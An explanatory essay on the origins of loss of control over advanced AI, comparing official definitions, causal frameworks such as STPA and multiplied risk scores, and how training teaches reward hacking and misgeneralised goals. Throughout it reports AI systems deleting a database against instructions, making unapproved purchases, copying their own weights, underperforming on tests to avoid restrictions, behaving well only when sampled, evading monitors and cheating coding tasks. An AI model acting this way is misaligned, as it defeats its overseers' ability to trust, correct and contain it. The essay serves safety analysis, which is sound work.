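# Where loss of control over advanced AI originates: software, hardware or deployment choices

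## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system, and what counts as the origin?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces the worry back more than 150 years to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both took it up in the early days of computing. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke publicly of future AI systems that might evade human oversight, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a parliamentary debate.

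It is harder to say where such a loss would begin. Someone new to the field might guess a bug in the code or a failure to unplug a machine. To judge those guesses, readers need some idea of what an AI system consists of.

### The layers of an AI system

The lowest layer of an AI system is hardware. Training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The chips sit in data centres, which need networks and electricity. Chips are still needed after training, because the model runs on them whenever it answers a question.

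Training distinguishes AI from ordinary software. A programmer writing a payroll program spells out each rule, whereas in deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose models, people write the learning procedure and choose the examples, and training determines how the model handles them. During pre-training, developers feed billions or trillions of pieces of text, pictures or sound through a network of simple connected units. When the network makes mistakes, the procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular task. In post-training, developers refine it for use, for example by training it further on selected data, or by rewarding outputs they like and penalising outputs they don't.

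Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Weights are data, so they can be copied. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, gives companies five days to report a serious security breach such as the removal of weights from secure storage, whether an intruder or the model itself copied them. Developers do not write the weights by hand, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviours training will produce.

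A model's weights do nothing on their own. The model runs inside a harness (many authors call it "scaffolding"), ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Many products also have filters that block harmful requests or answers. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

The harness also makes agents possible. An agent is an AI model connected to tools and able to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human intervention. The model receives a goal and produces a first step, such as a command to open a web page. The harness carries out the command and returns the result, and the model then produces the next step. This loop continues until the job is finished or something stops it. For example, an agent with a browser and a stored payment card can buy a train ticket,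 while a chatbot can only describe how to buy one.

The next layer is deployment, which covers where a system runs, for what purpose, and with what access and permissions. Access means the resources and channels the system can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions that someone has authorised it to take. Running a model only inside a company's own offices also counts as deployment.

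An organisation, usually a company, oversees all of this and decides how many chips to buy, which behaviour to reward in training, what goes into the harness and when to release the system. Often two organisations are involved, since one firm may build its product on another's model.

A small accident shows how causes in different layers can combine. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, report that a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but Operator bought it. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask for consent before any such irreversible step, and the training failed this time. The purchase also required a harness that could complete a checkout and a deployment in which nothing outside the model blocked an unapproved payment.

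### Two official definitions

Whether a purchase like that counts as loss of control depends on whose definition one uses, and legislators have started using the term before experts have agreed on its meaning. Stix and colleagues collected definitions from bills, consensus statements and research papers and found no common one. They focused on two that came from long consultations.

The European Commission's Code defines loss of control as the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is voluntary and gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its definition has no clause about recovery, so a loss of control that lasts only five minutes could qualify.

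Bengio and colleagues set a much higher bar. Systems must come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition had a vaguer phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", which left Stix and colleagues wondering whether a very expensive recovery would still fall under it. The 2026 wording settles that: it does. (The glossary at the back of the 2026 edition still has the old phrase.)

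Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the Code covers this case because users could not reliably direct the system. The *International AI Safety Report* does not, because people had no trouble regaining control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such incidents, because the Code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", a term the AI Act reserves for risks that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. That is a fair reading of the intent, but the Code's wording still includes "reliably", and current systems often fail to follow instructions reliably.

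A regulator who wants early notice of trouble has reason to prefer a wide definition. Gruetzemacher, who plans for catastrophes, adopts the narrow one because it excludes small cases. Here, the term "control failure" refers to those small cases, in which an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised but the event is limited and recoverable.

The definitions also differ in what they imply about origins. The Code's definition goes on to list possible sources, including misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception and power-seeking behaviour (quoted in full in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Every item concerns the model, and none covers an operator's actions, such as handing over a password. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, name the deployment environment alongside a system's capabilities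 and tendencies.

### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to clarify this by sorting events by size. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were detailed enough to estimate economic damage. They plotted each by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the chart to define three degrees of loss of control.

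*Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. The wiped database and the unwanted purchase are both examples. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage. Stix and colleagues took this limit from a 2011 exercise in which US officials decided how costly a cyberattack on data must be to count as a national event, and adjusted it for inflation.

*Bounded loss of control* covers events that do great damage but that people can contain, though perhaps with major sacrifices. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this category. In one, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports nearly stop operating. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

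*Strict loss of control* is the maximal and permanent case, above all human extinction. The remaining four scenarios are of this kind.

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees. One of their arguments is that no concrete scenario in the literature fell below the $1.4 billion threshold. This argument is fairly weak, because researchers who write scenarios tend to write about disasters, and that doesn't decide what the term should mean. The practical argument seems better. If every misbehaving shopping agent counts as loss of control, people will stop listening to warnings about it.

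Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on the chart's diagonal, and the chart does not distinguish a brief catastrophe from a modest harm that nobody can stop. They also acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented, since its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

Bounded loss corresponds fairly well to "extremely costly" in the 2026 definition, but strict loss corresponds less well to "impossible". Gruetzemacher points out that a permanent loss of control need not kill anyone, since people might live on indefinitely in a world they no longer control. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment from their study because it was too uncertain to assess by their method.

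### Active and passive loss

These events can be sorted by size, or by who or what undermines control. In active loss of control, the AI system's behaviour undermines human control, for instance by disabling a monitor or hiding what it has done. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. According to the House of Lords Library, this may happen because the system's decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because people trust automated decisions too much, or because competition pushes firms to automate more than they can supervise. For example, a bank has partly lost control if its staff approve every loan that a system recommends, without reading the files, even though the software never resisted them.

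A person can also start an "active" loss of control. They might design a system to be hard to control, out of malice or to protect it from interference. Some cases fit neither term well. Gruetzemacher uses "accidental loss of control" for cases where many AI systems interact faster than humans can intervene, although no system works against its overseers and the overseers have not given up.

The best-known official judgement about present danger covers only active loss of control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control as they defined it. Agents lost track of long tasks and struggled with unexpected obstacles. They could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, which a system would need to keep copies of itself running. Researchers had seen models try to undermine control in laboratory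 settings, including one that copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server, but such attempts typically failed in basic ways or were detected. This evidence dates from before December 2025, and incidents later in 2026 have reopened the question of how close current systems are to having these capabilities.

### Three senses of "origin"

People who argue about where loss of control originates are often answering different questions, because "origin" has at least three meanings. A car accident illustrates how they differ.

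A driver sets out with worn brakes. She has known about them for a month and has cancelled two repair appointments. The road is icy. A van in front stops suddenly, she brakes, and her car slides into it.

One kind of origin is a condition without which the crash would not have happened. The ice counts if the car would have stopped on a dry road, and the faulty brakes count if working brakes would have stopped it on the ice. On black ice, even working brakes might not have stopped the car, in which case the faulty brakes don't count, however bad they were. There are usually many such conditions, and finding one doesn't rule out the others, so it may be a mistake to ask whether the ice or the brakes caused the crash.

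The trigger is the event that sets off the accident, in this case the van stopping. It explains why the crash happened that morning and not the day before, when she drove on the same ice with the same brakes. The trigger is often trivial. If the van had driven on, a dog or a red light might have set off a similar crash a week later.

The origin can also mean the point where someone could most easily have prevented the accident. Here that is probably the garage appointment, where prevention would have cost a set of brake pads. The answer depends on who is asking, since the local council, unlike the driver, could have gritted the hill.

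Stix and colleagues draw a similar distinction between conditions and triggers for AI. Their condition is a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could acquire, enough capability, access and permissions to cause a loss of control. Their trigger, which they call a catalyst, is either an ordinary malfunction or misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Their practical advice focuses on where a system runs and what it may do, because, they argue, experts do not yet agree on which capabilities are dangerous or at what level, whereas an operator can withhold a permission today. Their account can therefore include capability, misalignment and deployment without contradiction.

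Misalignment may not be a trigger. A tendency learned in training may have been in the weights for months before anything happened, like the worn brakes. On that view, misalignment is another standing condition, and the trigger is something smaller, perhaps an unusual task or a badly worded instruction.

The European Commission's Code allows for a serious incident to have several causes. A company reporting one must describe the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to it. The company must also provide a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

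This approach works best for events with a clear beginning. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can happen so gradually that nobody can identify the moment it occurred, least of all in advance. Especially with passive loss, an investigator looking for a trigger may find only conditions that built up over years and several occasions when somebody could have intervened.

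## How do experts divide up the causes?

Researchers who list the causes of loss of control tend to ask either what an AI system would need to escape control or what the people who should be in charge would need to stay in charge. A slow approval process or an overworked reviewer can appear as a cause only on lists that start from the second question.

### Starting from the AI system

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) names three factors that must all be present for a loss of control. The system must have the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity to do so.

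Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant capabilities, without claiming that the list is complete. These include carrying out plans without supervision, producing false beliefs in people, recognising when it is being tested, and making copies of itself. They define each capability by a system's outputs and their effects, so researchers can ask whether a machine deceives people without first settling whether it is conscious.

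A system's propensity may be misaligned because of something that happened in training, which the next section discusses. Bengio and colleagues also count systems that a person deliberately sets against human control, perhaps after growing attached to a chatbot and wanting to free it from its restrictions. A propensity can therefore be a tendency that training left in the weights or the result of an instruction someone typed much later. The difference may not matter much for predicting what the system will do, but it matters a lot for finding where the loss of control originated.

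Capability and propensity are also hard to separate in practice. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. An evaluator can't tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the skill or has it but didn't use it.

The European Commission's Code of Practice has a different kind of list. The full definition, which Barrett and colleagues quote, names misalignment, self-replication, deception, power-seeking, self-reasoning, self-improvement, resistance to goal modification, and creating or improving AI models autonomously. These entries differ in kind and overlap, so they are not eight separate causes. Self-replication is an ability, while power-seeking and resistance to goal modification are, as Stix and colleagues point out, better described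 as behaviours. Misalignment might lie behind several of the others, so one misaligned system that deceived its overseers and copied itself would match three entries. The list works as a checklist, since a developer can test for each entry, but counting the entries can't show that most of the danger comes from training. The definition also leaves room for other sources, since it says only that risks "may emerge from" these.

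Stix and colleagues use a simpler division. They treat capabilities and propensities as intrinsic to the system, and its deployment context, access and permissions as extrinsic. They concentrate on the extrinsic factors because researchers disagree about capabilities. Researchers dispute, for example, whether a system must be able to copy itself before the wider skill of surviving and adapting on its own becomes dangerous. Companies also set different thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind set one at the point where AI has already sped up AI progress well beyond its historical rate. A system could cross one and not the other, and neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control.

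The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic factors can blur, though. If a system exploits a security hole to gain access that nobody meant it to have, an intrinsic factor has changed an extrinsic one. Stix and colleagues allow for this in explaining how the "state of vulnerability", their standing condition for a loss of control, arises. People under pressure from competitors might create that state by giving an advanced system wide permissions in a power grid, or the system might create it by getting around its restrictions.

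They compare the state of vulnerability to a bomb that has its wires and explosives in place but still has to be set off. They think only a malfunction could do that, either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which the system stops working as intended although its goals are fine. Their example of a pure malfunction comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. Users who asked what a strange string of letters beginning "SolidGold" referred to got an explanation of the word "distribute", because the string was so rare that the models had no sensible way to handle it.

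They argue from this that even if researchers solved misalignment completely, pure malfunctions would remain. Such faults are usually unknown until they happen, so nobody could prove in advance that a given system would never have one. Each change in the system's abilities or permissions also creates a new chance of failure. They conclude that society should assume a state of vulnerability will eventually lead to loss of control, and should try either to avoid that state or to keep the loss "suspended" with safeguards, monitoring and emergency plans.

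The strength of this argument depends on how the odds change over time. If the yearly chance of a disastrous malfunction stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. If engineers halved it every year, starting from 1%, the total chance over all future years would stay below 2%. Stix and colleagues give no estimate of the odds, so the argument better supports the claim that nobody can rule out such a malfunction than the claim that one will happen. For a pure malfunction to become an event that people can't stop, it would also have to keep doing great damage while they tried to end it, and the example of a wrong answer about a word gives no reason to expect that.

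Loss of control can also begin without a malfunction, for example when a bank's staff approve every loan without reading the file, even if the loan software is working perfectly.

### Starting from the people in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that people who write about losing control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would have been met anyway. On this view, control over a thing isn't enough. They give the example of a farmer who can't cook and so goes hungry despite an excellent harvest.

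Some experts argue that staying in control of advanced AI has four requirements. Suppose a town council uses several AI systems to help run its water supply.

The council must be able to set goals and change them later. It loses this ability if its members are too divided to decide anything, or if they keep pursuing a goal that no longer makes sense.

Control requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, repeatedly. The loop can fail if meters report too late, the decision stalls, or an engineer closes the correct valve too early or too late.

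It needs what Chin and colleagues call requisite variety, which means enough possible responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. The term comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. A thermostat that can only switch on a heater lacks requisite variety because it can't cool a hot room. Speed also matters, so a team that can check 50 alerts a day lacks variety when 5,000 arrive, however good its members are.

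Finally, the goals of the system's parts must serve the council's overall aims and not work against one another. The goals conflict if, for example, the council wants to save water but its billing system scores better when households use more.

Only the last of these requirements resembles what AI researchers usually mean by alignment, and it applies to human departments as well as to models. An AI system could undermine any of the other three without having a goal that conflicts with anyone's. For example, it might flood the council with reports or make decisions faster than anyone can review them. Chin and colleagues conclude that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and that systems far below superhuman intelligence could cause this.

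Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that a long drought would seem to count, with or without computers, because it could stop the council from achieving its goals. They accept that such losses have been possible for a long time. They also say that control comes in levels and depends on whose control one means, so the mayor might lose it while the water company keeps it. That seems right, but it means the claim that "humans have lost control" is incomplete until someone specifies which humans and which goals. The definition also does little to identify where in the AI system the trouble began.

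### One control loop, step by step

Engineers have used the idea of a control loop for decades to study accidents. Barrett and colleagues borrow a method that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed for dangerous industries. It has two parts. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is the theory that an accident happens when nothing keeps a system within its safety limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure for finding out how that might happen.

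Barrett and colleagues try it on an invented case. An intelligence agency obtains legal access to the group chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism. It has an AI agent read the chats and flag any sign of a bomb plot. The method divides this arrangement into five parts:

- The *controlled process* is whatever must stay within limits. Here it is the chat monitoring, including the AI agent and the human officers who receive its flags.
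- The *controller* makes decisions and gives commands. Here it is the staff who oversee the monitoring.
- The *process model* is the controller's picture of how the process works, such as the staff's belief that the agent understands the suspects' slang.
- The *actuator* is the channel through which commands take effect. Here, people update the agent, change the terms it looks for, or add extra checks on what it flags.
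- The *sensor* is the channel through which information comes back. Staff read samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the flags with plots that they hear about from other sources.

In each pass through the loop, information from the sensor shapes the staff's process model, the staff decide what to do, and the actuator carries their decision to the agent.

The analysis has four steps. Analysts first name the loss they want to prevent and the hazard that could lead to it. Here the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a bomb threat that nobody has identified. Next they draw the control loop. Then they ask how each of the controller's commands could be unsafe. The controller might fail to give a command, give it unnecessarily, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time. In the example, the staff might leave a failing agent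 in service, spoil a working one with a needless update, act too late, or take a faulty agent offline and bring it back too soon.

The last step is to ask why any of this would happen. Take the failing agent that stays in service. Barrett and colleagues find reasons all round the loop:

- The staff miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples, or have come to depend on the agent and keep using it despite its mistakes.
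- The suspects adopt new code words, and the staff don't realise that the agent's performance has dropped.
- The staff decide on an update, but testing and approval take so long that threats in the new code go unnoticed.
- Training has given the agent a strong tendency to protect privacy, so it doesn't flag chats where a flag would identify someone.
- The agent can predict which chats the staff will sample, and follows instructions only in those.

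The last item involves more than one part of the loop. The agent's behaviour, a sampling method the agent can predict, and the staff's confidence in the samples are all at fault. Barrett and colleagues say that most of their scenarios have this form.

In a stranger scenario, the agent discovers patterns that reveal bomb plots better than the terms the staff have chosen, and starts to rely on them. The staff notice that it has ignored some chats containing their terms, and order it back to the old method. An analyst who checked only whether the agent obeyed would count this as a success, but the chance of missing a bomb has gone up.

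The method's main advantage is that it covers office routines as well as the model's behaviour. It can also find accidents in which every part works, which a later section discusses. And it discourages the common mistake of fixing only the event that set off an accident, which leaves decayed controls as they are. According to Leveson, whose work Barrett and colleagues summarise, controls often decay while nothing goes wrong, because people grow complacent or their picture of the system becomes outdated.

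Barrett and colleagues study one simple loop, with a human controller, while the system is in operation. They acknowledge that they leave out design, regulation, groups of interacting agents and malicious people, and that they don't try to solve alignment or say whether anyone should build more capable systems. They don't compare STPA with rival methods, and they say that no method can guarantee finding every hazard. They report that their framework was straightforward to apply, but they applied it themselves to a hypothetical case. This shows that the method can produce plausible concerns, but not how likely any of them are, and their tables contain no probabilities.

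Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for a system much more intelligent than its controllers. In its favour, they note that engineers have already used it to study organisations, where a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know and can do far more than the executive. But they concede that an AI system might differ from a workforce in its speed and in how widely it could deceive. Employees also have reasons to cooperate, such as salaries and the law, that may not carry over to an AI system.

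### The schemes side by side

The table shows roughly where written software, training, hardware and deployment would fall in each scheme, though none of these researchers set out to divide causes that way. The last row covers a scoring system that Huang and colleagues propose, which the next part of this section explains.

| Scheme | Written software | Training | Hardware | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
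| Bengio and colleagues: capability, propensity, environment | Part of the environment | Source of capability and of most propensities | A resource the system might reach | A factor of its own |
| European Commission's Code: eight sources in the definition | No entry | Behind most entries | No entry | No entry |
| Stix and colleagues: intrinsic and extrinsic factors, plus a catalyst | Some pure malfunctions | Capabilities, propensities, misalignment | A resource the system might reach | Context, access and permissions |
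| Chin and colleagues: four requirements of control | Any part of the control loop | Goals that don't fit together | Sensors, and the physical power to intervene | Which goals people set and what they delegate |
| Barrett and colleagues: STAMP/STPA | Actuator and sensor | Behaviour of the controlled process | Network delays and faults | The controller's rules and beliefs |
| Huang and colleagues: three scores multiplied | No score | All three scores | No score | The same for every model |

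Hardware receives the least attention in these schemes. Most of the researchers behind them study models or the organisations that use them, so the limited coverage isn't evidence that hardware matters little. Written software rarely has its own category either. If a bug in the harness let an agent skip an approval step, Bengio and colleagues would class it as part of the environment, Stix and colleagues would perhaps call it a pure malfunction, and an STPA analyst might place it in the actuator. Investigators using different schemes could therefore report different causes even if they agreed on all the facts.

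Some questions don't fit the columns. One is who had the power to prevent the event. In the second Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that responsibility for managing the risks of agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and conclude that none of these can make agents safe alone. Another question is how far the harm spreads. Barrett and colleagues point to a 2018 classification that sorts global catastrophes by which critical systems they would hit, how the damage would spread, and why prevention would fail. The schemes above hardly address how damage spreads, although this may determine whether a control failure stays small.

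### Why the causes have no fixed shares

There is no single correct way to split the danger into percentages, such as how much comes from software and how much from deployment. An invented example shows why.

Suppose that a company runs an AI agent on many separate tasks. In each run there is a 1% chance that the agent attempts a certain harmful act. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it is able to complete the act. If it is able to, there is a 20% chance that nobody stops it. The chance that a run ends in harm is then:

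0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Better training might halve the first number, which would lower the result to 0.05%. Taking away one of the agent's tools might halve the second, and better monitoring might halve the third, and either change would have the same effect. Reducing any one of the three to zero would remove the danger. In that sense each factor is responsible for 100% of the danger, so the shares add up to 300%.

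Looking at changes over time doesn't help much. If all three numbers were half as large a year earlier, the chance of harm was 0.0125% and has since risen by 0.0875 percentage points. An analyst who changes the training number first, leaving the others at their old values, finds that it adds 0.0125 points, or a seventh of the rise. Another who changes it last finds that it adds 0.05 points, or four sevenths. Both are correct, because the effect of changing one number depends on the values of the others. Averaging over every possible order would give each factor a third, but that is only a convention for dividing up the rise and adds no information about the agent.

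The factors don't match the layers neatly, either. The agent's ability to complete the act depends on what it learned in training and which tools the harness gives it. Whether anyone stops it depends on monitoring software and on whether a person is watching at the time.

The example rests on several assumptions. Each percentage must apply to the cases that remain after the step before it. Monitoring might miss 20% of harmful acts in ordinary tests, for instance, while the agent attempts them mainly when it detects that monitoring is weak. The third percentage might then be 90%, which would raise the chance of harm more than fourfold, to 0.45%. The example also assumes that halving one factor does not change the others, but a more capable agent may be better at both completing the act and hiding it. It treats all runs as alike. If they are also independent, 1,000 runs give about a 63% chance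 of at least one harmful outcome, but copies of the same model may share a flaw and fail together. Finally, the example covers only harm that begins with an attempt by the system, which excludes passive loss of control.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use multiplication in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They start from theories of crime that explain harmful conduct by motivation, capability and weak control occurring together. They use 29 tasks to score each AI model on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evading monitoring, then multiply the three scores. The product isn't a probability, but as in the example, it is close to zero if any one of the scores is close to zero.

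They then put 13 models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when a model achieved the harmful objective and a second AI model monitoring it didn't detect this. The combined scores correlated strongly with the models' average failure rates (0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match). For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. Capability alone didn't explain the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capability, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in how well the two evaded monitoring.

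These numbers are less impressive than they look. Each scenario combined a motive, a capability and a way of evading the monitor, which are the same things the score measured, so some correlation was likely from the start. A high correlation also doesn't show that the scores should be multiplied, because adding them might predict failures about as well. Every model faced the same monitor in the same simulations, so any difference between models had to come from the models themselves. If the researchers had tested one model with different permissions and monitors, they would have attributed the differences in results to deployment choices.

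## Is loss of control a software fault, or does it come from training?

Most of the tendencies that worry researchers come from training rather than from code someone wrote, so they aren't bugs in the usual sense. Ordinary bugs still matter, partly because a mistake in the program that scores a model during training can teach the model a habit that may remain after an engineer fixes the program.

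### Written code and learned behaviour

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and its harness should require a person's approval for any payment over £1,000. A programmer typed "less than" where the rule needed "more than", so the agent pays a £5,000 invoice without approval. An engineer can find that line, correct it, and write a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. The correction is unlikely to affect anything else the agent does.

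Now suppose the harness is fine, but the agent tends to pay any invoice marked "final demand" without checking that the goods arrived. Nobody wrote that rule, but the agent may have learned it because clearing overdue invoices earned high scores in training. The tendency is stored somewhere in billions of weights, along with everything else the model can do, so there is no line of code to correct. The company can train the model further, add an instruction, or put a separate check in the harness. After retraining, it may find that the habit is rare across a few thousand test invoices, but it can't be sure what the agent will do with an invoice unlike any of them.

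AI systems often surprise even the people who build them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects 26 accounts of such surprises from the work of more than 100 researchers. Dharna, Lu and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think the same trial and error produces both brilliant moves in the board game Go and ways of cheating, so it may be hard to remove the cheating without losing the brilliant moves.

Adding an instruction may do little to correct behaviour a model learned in training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow written rules, including one against helping with serious harm. They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems. Afterwards, they reminded the models of the rules, either in the developer's instructions or at the start of the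 models' reasoning. Neither reminder brought the rate of harmful answers close to its level before the rewards.

Researchers can sometimes detect a learned tendency inside a model, though. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes two versions of GPT-4o, one of them trained on examples of cheating on coding tasks. Both scored 0% on the main test of misaligned behaviour, but an internal pattern of activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was stronger in the version trained on cheating. That gives an investigator a warning sign that the behavioural test missed, but it's much less useful than finding a faulty line of code that someone can correct.

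### Where ordinary bugs still matter

Much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers call everything around the model in this process the training environment. It includes the task files, the scoring program, the harness and the sandbox (a closed-off computer where the model can run commands without affecting anything outside). The training environment is ordinary software written by people, and it has bugs.

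These bugs can let a model pass coding tasks without solving them. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually build such tasks from public software projects. They copy a project, restore the version from before a programmer repaired a fault, and ask the model to fix that fault. The reward depends on hidden tests that the old version fails and the repaired version passes. But the copy often includes the project's whole history. If the developers forget to delete the history after the restored version, the model can find the programmer's repair, copy it, and get full marks.

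Mistakes like this seem to be common. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a developer's report on training AI agents, describes 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during one training run. The developers had audited the environments beforehand, but they found that increasingly capable agents trying to earn reward tested them more thoroughly. Some public environments leaked answers. SWE-Gym left the real repair in the project history, and SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Other environments contained broken tasks. R2E-Gym included problems with empty statements, and 982 tasks in TMax-15K lacked programs they needed. A model can't honestly solve a problem that has no statement, so any reward it earns there is for something other than solving it.

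The Chinese company Xiaomi had similar trouble with its MiMo models, which tended to cheat in early experiments. In one case from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model that had to repair a piece of software reasoned that there might be a more recent fix, installed a published version, and read the source code. The developers then cleaned up the environments and built a "hack agent" to look for remaining leaks. They fixed what it found and reran it until it could no longer cheat successfully in any environment. This is sensible, but it only shows that the environments can resist that agent, and a model in training may become better at finding leaks than the hack agent.

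A bug can also be a single wrong number. For *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), researchers deliberately added bugs to some simple training programs. In one, an agent moves around a grid collecting treasure. The researchers cut the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so the agent could earn more reward by staying near the small treasures than by crossing the grid. An engineer could correct the code in seconds, but an agent that had already trained on the wrong number would have learned to stay near the small treasures.

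*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that careful programming wouldn't solve the problem. Training has to compress what people value into something a computer can calculate, often a single number, which loses information. A developer could therefore remove every bug from the scoring program and still reward the wrong thing.

### How training can teach the wrong goal

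Goal misspecification means that the goal or reward given to a system is an imperfect stand-in for what people wanted. Dharna and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans a house. It might go wrong like this:

1. The owner wants a clean house with everything in its proper place.
2. That is hard to measure, so the designer rewards the robot for reducing visible clutter.
3. In training, the robot tries many actions. Putting a mug in the right cupboard reduces visible clutter, and so does pushing it under a table, which is quicker.
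4. The training procedure strengthens whatever earns the most reward, and the robot learns to hide things under tables and in the wrong cupboards.

Nothing in this story has malfunctioned. The program that measures clutter works, and the robot gets a good score.

The robot's behavior at the end is an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The flaw can be a poor choice of what to measure, as with the robot, or a bug, as with the coding task that leaked its answer. The training procedure treats both the same way because it receives only the score.

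Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. The standard example is an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in the early 2020s, using an agent far simpler than today's. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

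The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin. But in every training level, a system that aimed for the coin would have earned the same reward as one that aimed for the right-hand end, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. In the new levels, the agent was still skilled but didn't pursue the intended goal.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms that researchers use as synonyms or near-synonyms for reward hacking. The two should be kept apart because they need different remedies. The robot's designer needs a better reward, while the CoinRun agent needed more varied levels, since a more exact reward for touching the coin would have changed nothing.

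It can be hard to tell from a bad action which of these went wrong. If the agent pays every final demand, its developers may have rewarded speed, in which case the reward was at fault. Or they may have rewarded correct payments but trained the agent only on invoices from honest suppliers, which it was always right to pay at once.

### How a rare habit takes over

Simple arithmetic shows how strongly training can favour a cheat. Suppose a model has two ways of attempting a task. An honest method earns the reward 60% of the time, and an exploit earns it 90% of the time but never does the real job. At first the model uses the exploit in 1% of attempts. Each round of training multiplies each method's share of attempts by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

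After one round, the exploit has a weight of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and the honest method has a weight of 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, so the odds of the exploit have risen from 1:99 to 1.5:99. Each round multiplies the odds by 1.5, the ratio of 90% to 60%, so after *n* rounds they are 1.5ⁿ:99.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that earn the reward | Attempts that do the real job |
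|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 7% | 62% | 56% |
| 12 | 57% | 77% | 26% |
| 20 | 97% | 89% | 2% |

A developer who watched only the reward would see an apparent success rate climbing from 60% to 89% and think training was going well, even as the real success rate fell almost to zero.

The example also shows why repairing the scoring program isn't enough. Suppose an engineer notices the flaw after 12 rounds and corrects the program so that the exploit works only 30% of the time. The model still uses the exploit in 57% of attempts, because the correction didn't change its weights. Further training halves the odds of the exploit each round, so its use takes seven more rounds to fall back to 1%. If the company stops training as soon as it has fixed the bug, the model it releases will still use the exploit.

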